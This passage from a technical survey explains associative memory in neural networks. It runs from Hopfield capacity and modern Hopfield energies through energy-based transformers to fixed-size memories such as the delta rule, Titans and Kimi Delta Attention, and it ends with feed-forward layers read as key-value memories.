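A network of $n$ units can store only a small number of patterns, $m$, relative to its size. When its state equals one stored pattern, that pattern contributes about $n$ to each unit's input, with the correct sign. Each other pattern contributes a random amount of about $\sqrt n$, and together they add up to about $\sqrt{mn}$, so the correct signal dominates only while $m$ is well below $n$. In 1985 Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky put the limit at about $0.14n$, which means 1,000 units can hold roughly 140 random patterns. Conflicts between the patterns also create low points in the energy that match none of them.

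### Sharper energies

Apart from a constant, the classical energy equals $-\frac12\sum_\mu (x^\mu\cdot s)^2$. It adds up the squared overlaps between the state and the patterns. In 2016 Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield replaced the square with a steeper function $F$ and called the result a dense associative memory:

$$E(s)=-\sum_{\mu}F(x^\mu\cdot s)$$

With 100 units, a perfectly matching pattern has an overlap of 100, and a random one typically has an overlap of about 10. If $F$ squares the overlap, the match contributes 10,000 and a random pattern about 100 on average. If $F$ raises it to the fourth power, the match contributes 100 million and a random pattern about 30,000. The ratio rises from 100 to more than 3,000, so the network can store many more patterns before their combined contribution outweighs that of the match. For $F(z)=z^p$, the capacity grows as $n^{p-1}$. In 2017, Mete Demircigil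 and colleagues used an exponential for $F$, which makes the capacity grow exponentially with $n$.

### From the energy to attention

Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues extended this memory to continuous vectors in *Hopfield Networks Is All You Need* (2020). Let the columns of a matrix $X$ be the stored patterns $x_1,\dots,x_N$, and let $\xi$ be the state. Leaving out constants, their energy is

$$E(\xi)=\frac12\|\xi\|^2-\frac1\beta\log\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{\,\beta\,x_i\cdot\xi}$$

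The logarithmic term rewards a state that points towards a stored pattern, and the squared length keeps the state from growing without limit. Differentiating gives

$$\nabla E(\xi)=\xi-X\,\mathrm{softmax}(\beta X^\top\xi)$$

A gradient step of size one subtracts this from $\xi$, which leaves

$$\xi\leftarrow X\,\mathrm{softmax}(\beta X^\top\xi)$$

This step cannot overshoot, as gradient steps in general can. The logarithmic term, with its minus sign, is concave, so it lies on or below its tangent at the current state. Replacing the term with that tangent gives a simple bowl that touches the energy at the current state and lies on or above it elsewhere. The lowest point of the bowl is $X\,\mathrm{softmax}(\beta X^\top\xi)$, so moving there never raises the energy.

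If $\xi$ is the query and the patterns are the keys, one update computes the same weights as attention, but it uses them to average the keys, while attention averages separate values. Ramsauer and colleagues recovered ordinary attention by multiplying the result of one update by a value matrix. They also proved that if a pattern is well separated from the others, one update starting near it ends very close to it. On this account, a transformer doesn't repeat the update because doing so would improve the result very little.

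### Where the state comes to rest

Patterns are often not well separated, and then $\beta$ decides what the network settles into. Take four patterns in the plane, $(0.96,\pm0.28)$ and $(-0.96,\pm0.28)$. They form two close pairs, one on the right and one on the left. Because of the symmetry, the update splits into two independent equations:

$$\xi_1\leftarrow0.96\tanh(0.96\,\beta\,\xi_1),\qquad \xi_2\leftarrow0.28\tanh(0.28\,\beta\,\xi_2)$$

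The first coordinate can rest away from zero only if $0.96^2\beta>1$, which means $\beta$ above about 1.1. The second needs $0.28^2\beta>1$, or $\beta$ above about 12.8. This produces all three kinds of fixed point that Ramsauer and colleagues describe:

| β | Stable resting points | What the network returns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (0, 0) | The average of all four patterns |
| 5 | (0.96, 0) and (−0.96, 0) | The average of the nearer pair |
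| 50 | (±0.96, ±0.28) | A single stored pattern |

At $\beta=1$ the query doesn't affect the final answer, and at $\beta=5$ it only selects a pair of patterns. If the query is $(0.5,\,0.25)$, a damaged version of the upper right pattern, the first step gives $(0.94,\,0.09)$ and the third gives $(0.96,\,0.01)$. The first step repairs most of the damage, but the later steps erase the information about which pattern in the pair the query came from.

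Ramsauer and colleagues used these categories to sort the attention heads of trained transformers. Heads in early layers mostly averaged over all the patterns, and those in later layers mostly blended subsets of them. Heads did not typically retrieve a single pattern, which was the purpose of the 1982 network.

### One step against full retrieval

Smart, Bietti and Sengupta (2025), in *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers*, tested whether settling is useful. They trained a single attention layer to remove the noise from one vector, given 500 clean vectors from the same distribution. Each prompt used a new distribution, so the layer had to learn the distribution's shape from the context. The vectors had 16 dimensions and lay in a random subspace, on a random sphere or in eight clusters.

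The guess that minimizes expected squared error is the average of all clean vectors that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by their probability. When the clean vectors all have the same length, this average converges, as the context grows, to softmax attention with $\beta$ equal to one over the noise variance. The trained weight matrices were close to multiples of the identity matrix, as the theory predicts. In the cluster task, $\beta$ was about 5.1, while the idealized formula gives 10, but the result lay in the same region of low error.

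A layer with such weights takes exactly one gradient step on the energy

$$E(s)=\frac{1}{2\alpha}\|s\|^2-\frac1\beta\log\sum_{t}e^{\,\beta\,x_t\cdot s}$$

starting from the noisy vector, with step size $\alpha$. The context vectors are the stored patterns.

The subspace task shows most clearly why further steps do harm. The clean vectors had variance 2 in each direction of the subspace and the noise had variance 1, so the best guess projects the noisy vector onto the subspace and multiplies the result by 2/3. A second step would multiply by about 2/3 again, and full retrieval would shrink the answer to roughly zero for every query. Smart and colleagues illustrate the same problem with points on a circle, where repeated steps move the state to a distant minimum that no longer depends on the query.

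This is good evidence against treating settling as the purpose of attention, though only for tasks where a blend is the right answer. Next-token prediction is often such a task. In the earlier example of A B A B A C, a memory that settled on the best-supported successor of A would discard C. Some other problems have a single consistent solution. *Energy-Based Reasoners* trains small networks to lower a learned energy on Sudoku, mazes and graph colouring, where a blend of two valid answers is usually invalid. (*Energy-Based Reasoners* (2026) uses models of 1.8 to 7.1 million parameters.)

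For language, then, the guarantee about resting points applies to states that a one-step layer never reaches. The energy still explains the direction of the step, but it explains much less about the output.

### The Energy Transformer and the price of symmetry

The *Energy Transformer* (2023), by Benjamin Hoover and colleagues, instead computes entirely by repeatedly lowering an energy. This energy is the sum of an attention term, which relates the tokens to one another, and a Hopfield term, which compares each token with patterns learned in training. To complete an image, the network starts with some patches masked and updates all the token vectors together to lower the energy. The vectors for visible patches barely change, while those for masked patches change until they fit the rest of the image. Hoover and colleagues tested the network on images and graphs, not on language.

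Using a single energy restricts the weights, because a layer's update can be the gradient of an energy only if its matrix of partial derivatives is symmetric, the continuous counterpart of $W_{ij}=W_{ji}$. Xu, Couturier and colleagues (2026) derive the restrictions for a transformer in *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization*. In attention, the key matrix must also serve as the value matrix, and the query matrix as the output matrix, which halves the number of weights. In a gated feed-forward layer, one matrix must serve two roles, which removes a third of the weights. For the whole network to descend one energy, every step must also reuse the same block, since different weights would define a different energy.

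Energy-based retrieval is also harder to apply to language. In a shared energy, any token that affects another is also affected by it. A language model's mask allows influence in only one direction, and Dehmamy and colleagues point out that simply adding the mask breaks the Energy Transformer's guarantee. Next-token prediction also has to turn every token into its successor, whereas pattern completion leaves the known parts in place.

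Their own model, NRGPT, gives each token a separate energy that depends only on itself and earlier tokens. Tokens settle in order, and the energy of a later one may rise while earlier ones are still moving. The proof that it eventually falls restricts how the model scales its steps, and the best-performing models did not always satisfy that restriction. Early stopping also suffers because, as Dehmamy and colleagues concede, the energy is a reliable signal only if all preceding tokens stay fixed, which would give up the transformer's ability to process a text in parallel.

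A 128-million-parameter NRGPT trained on OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens, reached a validation loss of 3.30. A standard transformer of nearly the same size reached 2.93, and a transformer that reuses a single block reached 3.08. Reusing one block therefore seems to account for 0.15 of the gap between NRGPT and the standard transformer. The other 0.22 seems to come from the energy constraint or the difficulty of tuning a model under it. The size of this second effect is uncertain, because smaller versions of NRGPT and the block-reusing transformer with equal width had nearly equal losses, 3.47 and 3.45. NRGPT also needs up to twice as much computation per step as the block-reusing transformer.

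NRGPT scored 29.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, compared with 28.0% for the standard transformer and 26.0% for the block-reusing one. Guessing gives 25%, and Dehmamy and colleagues advise treating the result with caution.

Xu and colleagues give up the single energy and get better results. Each of their layers has its own weights and its own energy, and takes only one or two steps. They drop the $\frac12\|\xi\|^2$ term from the attention energy, so a step adds the softmax average to the state, as a transformer's layers do. Without that term, the energy has no minimum for the state to settle into. Their models, with 86 to 256 million parameters, roughly matched the perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of Llama-style transformers that had more parameters. Two steps per layer worked better than one, but three or more gave no consistent gain. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty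 of training through many steps.

### The largest energy-based language models

Larger energy-based language models use a different kind of energy. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, 2025) feeds a context and a candidate prediction into a transformer, which outputs a single number, the energy, measuring how badly they fit together. The model starts from a random prediction and improves it by gradient descent on that energy. *OpenEBFM* (Pu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar score to adjust an extra vector, which then helps an ordinary output layer predict the next token.

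In both designs, the transformer learns the energy function. *Stochastic Attention via Langevin Dynamics on the Modern Hopfield Energy* (2026) calls such an energy a black box, unlike the Hopfield energy, whose gradient has an exact formula. The original argument for energy functions, that one can work out the resting points from the stored patterns, therefore does not apply.

| Work | Largest language model | Energy | Result against a transformer |
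| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dehmamy and colleagues | 128 million parameters | Hopfield-style | Loss of 3.30 against 2.93 |
| Xu and colleagues | 256 million | Hopfield-style, separate for each layer | Similar perplexity with fewer weights |
| Gladstone and colleagues | 800 million | Learned score | Perplexity of 33.4 against 31.4 |
| Pu and colleagues | 1.03 billion | Learned score | 44.7% against 39.8% on 19 tests |

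The evidence for Hopfield-style energies in language therefore comes only from small models. The largest has about a fortieth as many parameters as the bigger Memory Mosaics v2 model.

Gladstone and colleagues compared their energy model with a transformer using identical training setups. The energy model had slightly worse perplexity on the training distribution but better perplexity on three of four other datasets. Their main claim is that the energy model improved up to 35% faster than the transformer as they increased data, model size or computation. They expect it to overtake the transformer at much larger scales, but they have not trained a model large enough to show this. Extra gradient steps, combined with choosing the lowest-energy candidate, improved perplexity by up to 29%, so repeated descent can help when the energy is a learned score.

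Pu and colleagues report the strongest result, after training on up to 10 billion tokens of the DCLM web corpus, but their model takes only one gradient step from a random start. Their comparison holds the number of layers fixed but not the computation, and the energy model uses more computation per token because it computes the energy and its gradient before predicting. On the larger tests, the transformer's scores are all multiples of 0.2%, which suggests samples of 500 questions. The energy model's scores don't fit this pattern, so the two may not have answered the same questions, although sampling error alone is unlikely to produce a five-point gap.

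*Energy-guided Recursive Model* (2026) compares learned and Hopfield energies in a small experiment. It starts from a trained energy-based transformer with a perplexity of 44.19 and generates eight candidate predictions. Choosing among them by the transformer's learned energy lowers perplexity to 44.18, while using Hopfield energies over stored examples of how texts continued lowers it to 43.42. The larger gain is still under 2%, but it comes from the energy whose stored examples researchers can inspect.

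Training at larger scale is also difficult because learning through a gradient step requires gradients of gradients, which the standard software for splitting a model across many processors does not yet handle well. Pu and colleagues therefore had to fit their whole model into the memory of a single GPU.

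## Fixed-size memories: compressing the context into a matrix or a small network

Memory Mosaics and modern Hopfield networks store every item separately, so, as with attention, the computation they need grows faster than the length of the text. A fixed-size memory compresses the text into a matrix or a small neural network whose size doesn't depend on the text's length. Each new token therefore takes the same amount of computation, and the total grows only in proportion to the length.

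A fixed-size memory saves a lot of space on long texts. An ordinary attention head with 128-dimensional keys and values stores 256 numbers per token, or 256 million after a million tokens. Kimi K3, a language model Moonshot AI released in July 2026, replaces that growing store in most of its layers with one 128×128 matrix per head, as codepointer describes in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. The matrix holds 16,384 numbers, as many as the ordinary head stores for 64 tokens.

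The designs in this family also all fit a function to the key-value pairs in the text so far. They differ mainly in how they fit it.

### Adding up the pairs

Linear attention, which Angelos Katharopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2020, is the simplest member of this family. Its most basic form removes the exponential and the normalization from attention, leaving the matrix memory $M=\sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}$ that Kohonen and others described in 1972. The model can discard the key-value pairs and keep only $M$, adding $v_t k_t^{\top}$ for each new token. The exponential would prevent this, because $e^{q\cdot k_i}$ cannot be written as a dot product of two finite-dimensional vectors, one computed from the query and the other from the key.

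Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) show in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* that, apart from a normalizing factor, linear attention also matches a design from the early 1990s. In that design, one network with ordinary trained weights continually rewrites the "fast" weights of another.

A small example shows the weakness of adding. Suppose a memory stores the value 1 under the key $(1,0)$ and the value 2 under the key $(0.6,\,0.8)$. The values are single numbers, so $M$ is a row of two:

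$$M=1\cdot(1,\,0)+2\cdot(0.6,\,0.8)=(2.2,\,1.6)$$

The query $(1,0)$ returns 2.2, although the stored value is 1. The two keys have a dot product of 0.6, so 0.6 times the second value is added to the result. This error is called interference. Orthogonal keys avoid it, but a $d$-dimensional space can contain at most $d$ of them.

Schlag and colleagues measured this limit by training small models to read a list of random key-value pairs and then return the value for one key, which was revealed only after the list. With 64-dimensional keys, linear attention began to make errors at about 60 pairs. When a function expanded each key to 128, 256 or 384 dimensions, errors began at close to that number of pairs. Softmax attention did better than all of these, although it had difficulty converging fully with more than 500 pairs.

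### The delta rule

Schlag and colleagues replaced the sum with a correction. When a new pair arrives, the memory first looks up what it currently returns for that key, then writes only the difference:

$$M_t=M_{t-1}+\beta_t\,(v_t-M_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

This is the delta rule, which Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published in 1960. The network computes the writing strength $\beta_t$, a number between 0 and 1 unrelated to bandwidth, from the current token. The memory stays unchanged when $\beta_t=0$, and the new value completely replaces the old one when $\beta_t=1$ and the key has length one.

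In the example with $\beta_t=1$, the first pair gives $M=(1,0)$. For the second key, $M$ returns 0.6, which is 1.4 too low, so the memory adds $1.4\cdot(0.6,\,0.8)$ and ends at $(1.84,\,1.12)$. It now returns the correct value of 2 for the second key, but 1.84 instead of 1 for the first. Each write corrects the newest pair and may disturb older ones. A second pass over both pairs would bring the first answer down to 1.30, and a third to 1.11, but the model processes the text only once.

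An exact solution exists. The matrix $(1,\,1.75)$ returns both values correctly, and ordinary least squares finds it:

$$M=\Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_i k_i k_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

The first factor is what linear attention computes. The second corrects for the overlap between keys, and linear attention leaves it out.

| Memory | Stored state | Answer for (1, 0), correct value 1 | Answer for (0.6, 0.8), correct value 2 |
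| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum rule | (2.2, 1.6) | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Delta rule | (1.84, 1.12) | 1.84 | 2 |
| Exact least squares | (1, 1.75) | 1 | 2 |
| Softmax attention, bandwidth setting 20 | both pairs | 1.0003 | 1.9997 |

Even least squares cannot exceed the capacity limit. If we add a third pair, with key $(0,1)$ and value 0, no matrix fits all three pairs, because the matrix that fits the first two returns 1.75 for the new key. The least-squares matrix returns 1.42, 1.30 and 0.56 for the three keys.

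One advantage of the delta rule over a plain set of pairs is that, at full writing strength, a new value for a key replaces the old one. After the sequence A B A B A C, the memory returns C for the key A rather than a blend of B and C. Schlag and colleagues tested this with lists of 40 pairs that reused 20 keys, where the correct answer was the latest value for each key. The sum rule failed, and their delta rule did best.

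On Wikipedia articles, models of about 90 million parameters reached a test perplexity of 33.0 with the sum rule, 31.5 with the delta rule and 29.6 with ordinary attention. The gap between the two rules grew when the researchers carried the memory over from one stretch of text to the next. Linear attention with the sum rule then had a perplexity above 260, while the delta rule reached 29.4. A transformer with a limited cache of past tokens needed about eight times as much stored state as the delta rule to come close (30.1), and with 48 times as much it reached 25.5. The delta rule therefore used its storage much more efficiently, but keeping the tokens gave lower perplexity when there was enough storage.

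The delta rule was hard to train at scale because each write depends on the matrix left by the previous write. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) shows how to compute many writes at once, and most later designs build on the rule. Exact least squares is harder to parallelize. In *DEPTH MEMORY*, González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues (2026) use it to carry information from layer to layer within one token, where computation is sequential anyway. Their models of 400 million and 1.5 billion parameters had lower perplexity than the alternatives they tested.

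### One regression, many architectures

Linear attention and the delta rule both approximate the same least-squares problem. Wang and colleagues turn this observation into a general scheme, test-time regression. At each token, the memory fits a function $m$ to the pairs so far:

$$m_t\approx\arg\min_{m}\;\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{t}\gamma_i\,\|v_i-m(k_i)\|^2$$

It retrieves by applying $m_t$ to the query. Choosing an architecture then means choosing the weights $\gamma_i$, the type of function $m$, and the minimization algorithm.

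Linear attention gives every pair equal weight, uses a matrix for $m$, and takes a single gradient step from zero on all pairs together. The delta rule takes one gradient step for each pair as it arrives. Letting the weights fade with age leads to the update

$$M_t=\gamma_t M_{t-1}+v_t k_t^{\top}$$

This forgetting factor also appears in RetNet and Mamba-2, two recurrent designs that their inventors derived in other ways. Gated DeltaNet (2024) combines forgetting with the delta rule, and Wang and colleagues show that this combination amounts to gradient descent with a penalty on large matrices.

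Softmax attention belongs to the same scheme, but it weights each key-value pair by how close the key is to the query. It can't fit a function until the query arrives, so it has to keep all the pairs, whereas a matrix memory fits one function in advance and uses it for every query. Statisticians call methods like softmax attention nonparametric because the fitted function grows with the data instead of having a fixed set of parameters.

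Wang and colleagues compared these choices without any trained weights. They generated 256 keys of 64 dimensions from a random process whose behavior changed after the first quarter, and tested how well each layer predicted the next step. Linear attention had the largest errors because it does not account for the correlation between the components of the keys. Exact least squares with equal weights handled the correlation but never recovered from the change, because it gave old pairs as much weight as new ones. Softmax attention adapted quickly because the old keys were not close to the new queries.

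The scheme describes how a layer stores pairs but offers little guidance on which pairs are worth storing. Recurrent language models usually compute each key from the last few tokens, using a filter called a short convolution. Wang and colleagues note that performance drops severely without it. The filter lets one layer store a link between neighbouring tokens, as the leaky average and the look-ahead value do in Memory Mosaics.

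Other researchers also vary the loss. *PROTEUS* (Bayat, Behrouz and colleagues, 2026) describes linear attention as taking gradient steps on $-v_t\cdot Mk_t$ rather than on the squared error. The gradient of that loss does not depend on $M$, so the memory writes a pair at full strength even if it already returns the right value. This is why repeated pairs accumulate under the sum rule.

### Small networks as memories

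If the memory is a function fitted to pairs, it doesn't have to be a matrix. Titans, which Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google introduced in 2024, uses a small neural network whose weights change as it reads. It applies gradient descent with momentum:

$$S_t=\eta_t S_{t-1}-\theta_t\nabla L_t,\qquad M_t=(1-\alpha_t)M_{t-1}+S_t$$

$L_t$ is the squared error on the newest pair, and its gradient is large when the memory predicts that pair badly. The momentum term $S_t$ carries part of each update over to the following tokens, so an unexpected token continues to affect later writes to the memory. The factor $1-\alpha_t$ lets old content fade.

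*ATLAS* (Behrouz, Li and colleagues, 2025) minimizes the memory's error on a window of recent pairs, whereas Titans and the delta rule use only the newest pair. It also replaces plain gradient descent with Muon, an optimizer that uses approximate information about the curvature of the loss, and expands each key into products of its components before storing it.

This expansion reduces interference the same way Krotov and Hopfield's steeper functions did. With suitable quadratic features, the dot product of the two example keys falls from 0.6 to its square, 0.36, and the sum rule returns 1.72 for the first key instead of 2.2. The expanded keys have three dimensions, so least squares can now fit the third pair too. Behrouz and colleagues prove that a matrix with features up to degree $p$ can store on the order of $d^p$ pairs, compared with $d$ for plain keys.

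But the extra capacity requires a larger matrix. Keys of 128 dimensions have 8,256 distinct quadratic products, so the matrix becomes about 64 times larger. Including every term of the exponential's series would require infinitely many features, which is another way to see why softmax attention has no fixed-size state.

| Design | Function | Pairs used at each step | Fitting method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
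| Linear attention | Matrix | All, equally | One gradient step from zero |
| RetNet, Mamba-2 | Matrix | All, fading with age | One gradient step from zero |
| Delta rule | Matrix | Newest | One gradient step |
| Gated DeltaNet | Matrix | Newest | One gradient step, with forgetting |
| Titans | Small network | Newest | Gradient descent with momentum and forgetting |
| ATLAS | Small network on expanded keys | A recent window | Muon, with forgetting |
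| Softmax attention | A constant near the query | All, by closeness to the query | Exact |

Behrouz and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens. At the largest size, ATLAS had a perplexity of 14.97 on Wikipedia text and averaged 57.6% on eight tests, mostly of common sense. The corresponding figures were 15.60 and 56.8% for Titans, and 18.53 and 52.3% for a transformer.

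The transformer's scores may be unreliable because Behrouz and colleagues took their baselines from earlier papers. Bayat and colleagues later reported a transformer of the same size, trained on as many tokens from the same source, that averaged 55.8% on the same eight tests. Titans averaged 57.0% in that comparison. Its lead shrank from 4.6 points to 1.1, so most of the gap seems to have come from a weak baseline. The two studies trained on different context lengths, which may account for some of the change.

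The most striking result for ATLAS is an accuracy above 80% at 10 million tokens on BABILong, a benchmark that scatters facts through a very long text. Titans performed similarly up to one million tokens and then declined. Behrouz and colleagues fine-tuned ATLAS on this benchmark and used a layout from Titans that combines the memory with attention over short segments. The result is good evidence that a compressed memory can retain selected facts over very long texts, but weaker evidence that it can recall arbitrary details, because fine-tuning had trained the model on the type of fact it would need.

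In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) extend the scheme to training itself. A layer that learns by gradient descent associates its inputs with error signals, so they treat the layer, and even the optimizer, as an associative memory. They describe a model as a set of nested memories, each updating at its own rate. On this view, a standard transformer has only the two extreme rates, because its attention adapts to every token and its feed-forward weights never change after training. Their design, HOPE, adds memories that update at intermediate rates, and they report promising results on language modelling, long texts and learning new material over time.

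Bayat and colleagues tested a version called Hope-Attention, which keeps softmax attention and replaces the feed-forward layer with a chain of networks that update at different intervals. With 1.3 billion parameters, it averaged 56.9%, about a point above their transformer and level with Titans. The gains are modest, and all the models are small by current standards.

### Deciding before the question

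Zhang and Bottou object that a compressed memory has to select what to keep before the question arrives. If a text lists a thousand telephone numbers and ends with a question about one of them, a memory that keeps every pair still contains that number and can retrieve it. A fixed-size memory has to compress all thousand as they come in, before the question specifies which one is needed.

As in the proof about Alice and Bob, a memory that can answer a question about any of $n$ random bits must contain at least $n$ bits, whatever its update rule. But real texts are far more predictable than random bits, and the memories in real models are large. If all 69 of Kimi K3's matrix-memory layers have 96 heads of the size codepointer describes, they hold about 109 million numbers, or over a hundred for each token of a million-token text. In practice, interference and training probably limit these memories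 more than storage size does.

Zhang and Bottou support the objection with older published scores. On RULER, a set of synthetic tests for long texts, the recurrent model RWKV-5 scored 51.4 at 4,000 tokens, while the transformer Llama-2 scored 95.0. Both models have 7 billion parameters. RWKV-5 also scored about zero on TACRED, where the model has to learn from examples in its input how to label the relation between two names. The two models differed in training data as well as architecture, so these scores can't isolate the effect of the memory.

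In a newer and better controlled study, Bayat and colleagues trained several designs on texts of 8,000 tokens, then hid a passkey, a number or a long random identifier in texts of up to 16,000 tokens. Comba, from 2025, is another memory based on the delta rule.

| Model | Passkey, 16K tokens | Number, 16K | Identifier, 8K | Identifier, 16K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 83.8 | 96.4 | 72.0 | 48.4 |
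| Hope-Attention | 100 | 96.8 | 72.8 | 50.0 |
| Titans | 100 | 69.4 | 42.8 | 21.4 |
| Comba | 99.4 | 13.4 | 13.8 | 7.4 |

The compressed memories beat the transformer on the passkey, which stands out from its surroundings, so a model can learn to keep it. They do far worse than the transformer on the identifier, even at the length they trained on. They also do far worse when the text contains several similar items and only the question shows which one is wanted. At 16,000 tokens, the transformer scored 60.8 on that test and Titans scored 11.8. The objection holds for this test, which is close to the case that Zhang and Bottou describe.

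### Better use of the same space

Researchers have responded partly by managing the fixed space more carefully. Bayat and colleagues argue that early tokens fill an empty memory without pressure to compress, so later tokens have to overwrite them. Their method, Proteus, divides the memory into 16 blocks and unlocks them one by one as the text proceeds. At 1.3 billion parameters, it raised the average score of each of four designs by 0.4 to 1.1 points. It also raised Titans' score on the identifier task at 16,000 tokens from 21.4 to 29.8, still well below the transformer's 48.4.

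More selective forgetting helps too. Gated DeltaNet fades the whole matrix by one factor per head at each step. Kimi Delta Attention, the rule in Kimi K3, has a separate factor for each dimension of the key. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) gives the update, which in the notation used here is

$$M_t=M_{t-1}D_t+\beta_t\,(v_t-M_{t-1}D_t k_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

$D_t$ is a diagonal matrix of fading factors. In the two-dimensional example, it could erase the second entry of $M$ and leave the first alone. If all the factors are equal, forgetting works as it does in Gated DeltaNet. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) directly compares the two rules in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. Switching from Gated DeltaNet to the newer rule lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 points. It also improved information extraction, which depends on recall, by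 2 to 4 points.

### Memories that grow and layers that remember

Other designs let the memory grow with the text. Bayat and colleagues name two, log-linear attention and memory caching. Log-linear attention keeps several summaries of the past, and their number grows with the logarithm of the text's length. Memory caching saves copies of earlier states so that the model can use them when it processes later tokens. Both fall between a single matrix and a full store of pairs, and both give up constant size, which was the family's main attraction.

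The most common solution in large models is a hybrid of compressed memory and attention. Some hybrids limit attention to a window of recent tokens. In tests by Behrouz and colleagues, one such hybrid of ATLAS raised accuracy from 84.0% to 97.0% at finding a number in 16,000 tokens. Other hybrids keep full attention in a few layers, which can look up any earlier token directly.

*KIMI LINEAR*, a 2025 paper from Moonshot AI, uses three layers of Kimi Delta Attention for each layer of full attention, so only a quarter of the layers need a store that grows with the text. The paper reports that this hybrid equals or beats full-attention models of matching scale and training on both short and long texts. This is the best reply to the objection so far, because the comparison holds the training recipe fixed. The result supports the hybrid but is little evidence of what the compressed layers could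 do alone.

Developers have since adopted the mixture at much larger sizes. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, from September 2025, uses Gated DeltaNet. The AliceAI model, with 80 billion parameters, has the same three-to-one ratio as Kimi Linear. The largest example is Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) calls the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI lists 69 of its 93 layers as using Kimi Delta Attention and 24 as using full attention, and the model accepts up to a million tokens. A very large model can therefore use compressed memories in most of its layers. How much they contribute to K3's quality is unclear, because Moonshot AI changed other parts of the design at the same time.

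According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*, the model uses full attention in every fourth layer and in the last one, all without position encoding. The compressed layers process tokens in sequence and fade old content, so they can supply information about order, much as the leaky averages do in Memory Mosaics. The 24 full-attention layers still keep an entry for every token, and their computation grows with the square of the text's length.

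## How far Memory Mosaics differ from attention

Even the largest models with compressed memories keep some attention layers, and some researchers doubt that attention needs replacing. They think a transformer is already a network of associative memories, so researchers should learn to read those memories. If they are right, the case for Memory Mosaics depends on what the changes to attention add and whether the same changes could be made to a transformer.

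### Reading the weight matrices

Bietti and colleagues, Bottou among them, gave this view an exact form. They treat a weight matrix as a sum of stored pairs, each with its own strength $\alpha_{ij}$:

$$W=\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j\,u_i^{\top}$$

If the input vectors $u_i$ and the output vectors $v_j$ are nearly orthogonal and have length one, then $v_j^{\top}Wu_i$ is close to $\alpha_{ij}$. A researcher can therefore test whether $W$ links "Hakuna" to "Matata" by multiplying $W$ by the input vector for "Hakuna" and taking the dot product of the result with every word's output vector. If the link exists, the dot product should be highest for "Matata".

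Training produces matrices of this form. Take a matrix that predicts the next token from the current token $z$ alone, with fixed input vectors $w_E$ and output vectors $w_U$. For each occurrence of $z$, gradient descent changes the matrix on average by

$$\Delta W=\eta\sum_{k}\big(p(k\mid z)-\hat p(k\mid z)\big)\,w_U(k)\,w_E(z)^{\top}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $p$ is how often $k$ actually follows $z$, and $\hat p$ is the model's current estimate of $p$. Like the delta rule, this update writes only the error, which is the difference between $p$ and $\hat p$. If "Matata" always follows "Hakuna" but the model gives it a probability of 0.1, the update strengthens that pair in proportion to 0.9 and weakens the pairs linking "Hakuna" to other words.

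Bietti and colleagues used such readings to track how an induction head formed in a simplified two-layer transformer, in detail that a loss curve would not show. For each matrix, they listed the pairs it should contain and measured how often the right output scored highest. The matrix that turns the head's result into a predicted token learned its pairs first, and the matrices that match queries to keys learned nothing until then. The first layer stored the links between neighbouring positions much sooner for the first 64 positions than for later ones, probably because most characters first occur early in a text.

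The method needs a hypothesis about what each matrix contains, and that hypothesis can fail even in a small model. When Bietti and colleagues trained all the layers together, the readings for two matrices worsened late in training. They suspect that the feed-forward layer had begun to use the induction head's output to choose between competing predictions, a role not covered by their list of expected pairs. Their model had one head per layer, fixed random vectors and a vocabulary of 65 characters. They acknowledge that each matrix's role becomes harder to identify with more heads and layers.

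A single matrix $W$ is also limited because it is linear. Since $W(u_1+u_2)=Wu_1+Wu_2$, its output for "New" and "York" together is always the sum of its outputs for each word. Storing a separate output for the city requires a nonlinear layer.

*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* extends the memory reading to any linear layer trained by gradient descent. (*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) is not limited to transformers.) Each training step adds the product of an error signal $e_t$ and an input $x_t$, so the trained layer computes

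$$Wq=W_0q+\sum_t e_t\,(x_t\cdot q)$$

The keys are the training inputs and the values are the error signals. This description is exact, but it holds for so many networks that it is not evidence that transformers are especially easy to interpret. The sum for a large model would also have billions of terms.

### Feed-forward layers as memories

A transformer's feed-forward layers hold most of its weights, and the two matrices in each layer resemble a list of keys and a list of values. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) examined what these layers store in a model trained on Wikipedia articles. The model had 16 layers with 4,096 key-value pairs each. For each of 160 random keys, the researchers collected the 25 training passages that activated it most, and graduate students looked for patterns in them.

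The students found at least one pattern for every key. One key in the first layer responded to passages ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer to text about television shows. In general, keys in the lower layers responded to particular words and those in the upper layers to topics and meanings.

The values were harder to read. Geva and colleagues converted each value into probabilities for the next token, then checked whether the most likely token matched the one that followed the pair's most activating passage. The tokens almost never matched in the first ten layers, and matched for at most 3.5% of pairs in the layers above. That is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but most values still didn't rank the correct token first. A typical input activated hundreds of pairs, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction was a token that no single pair ranked first.

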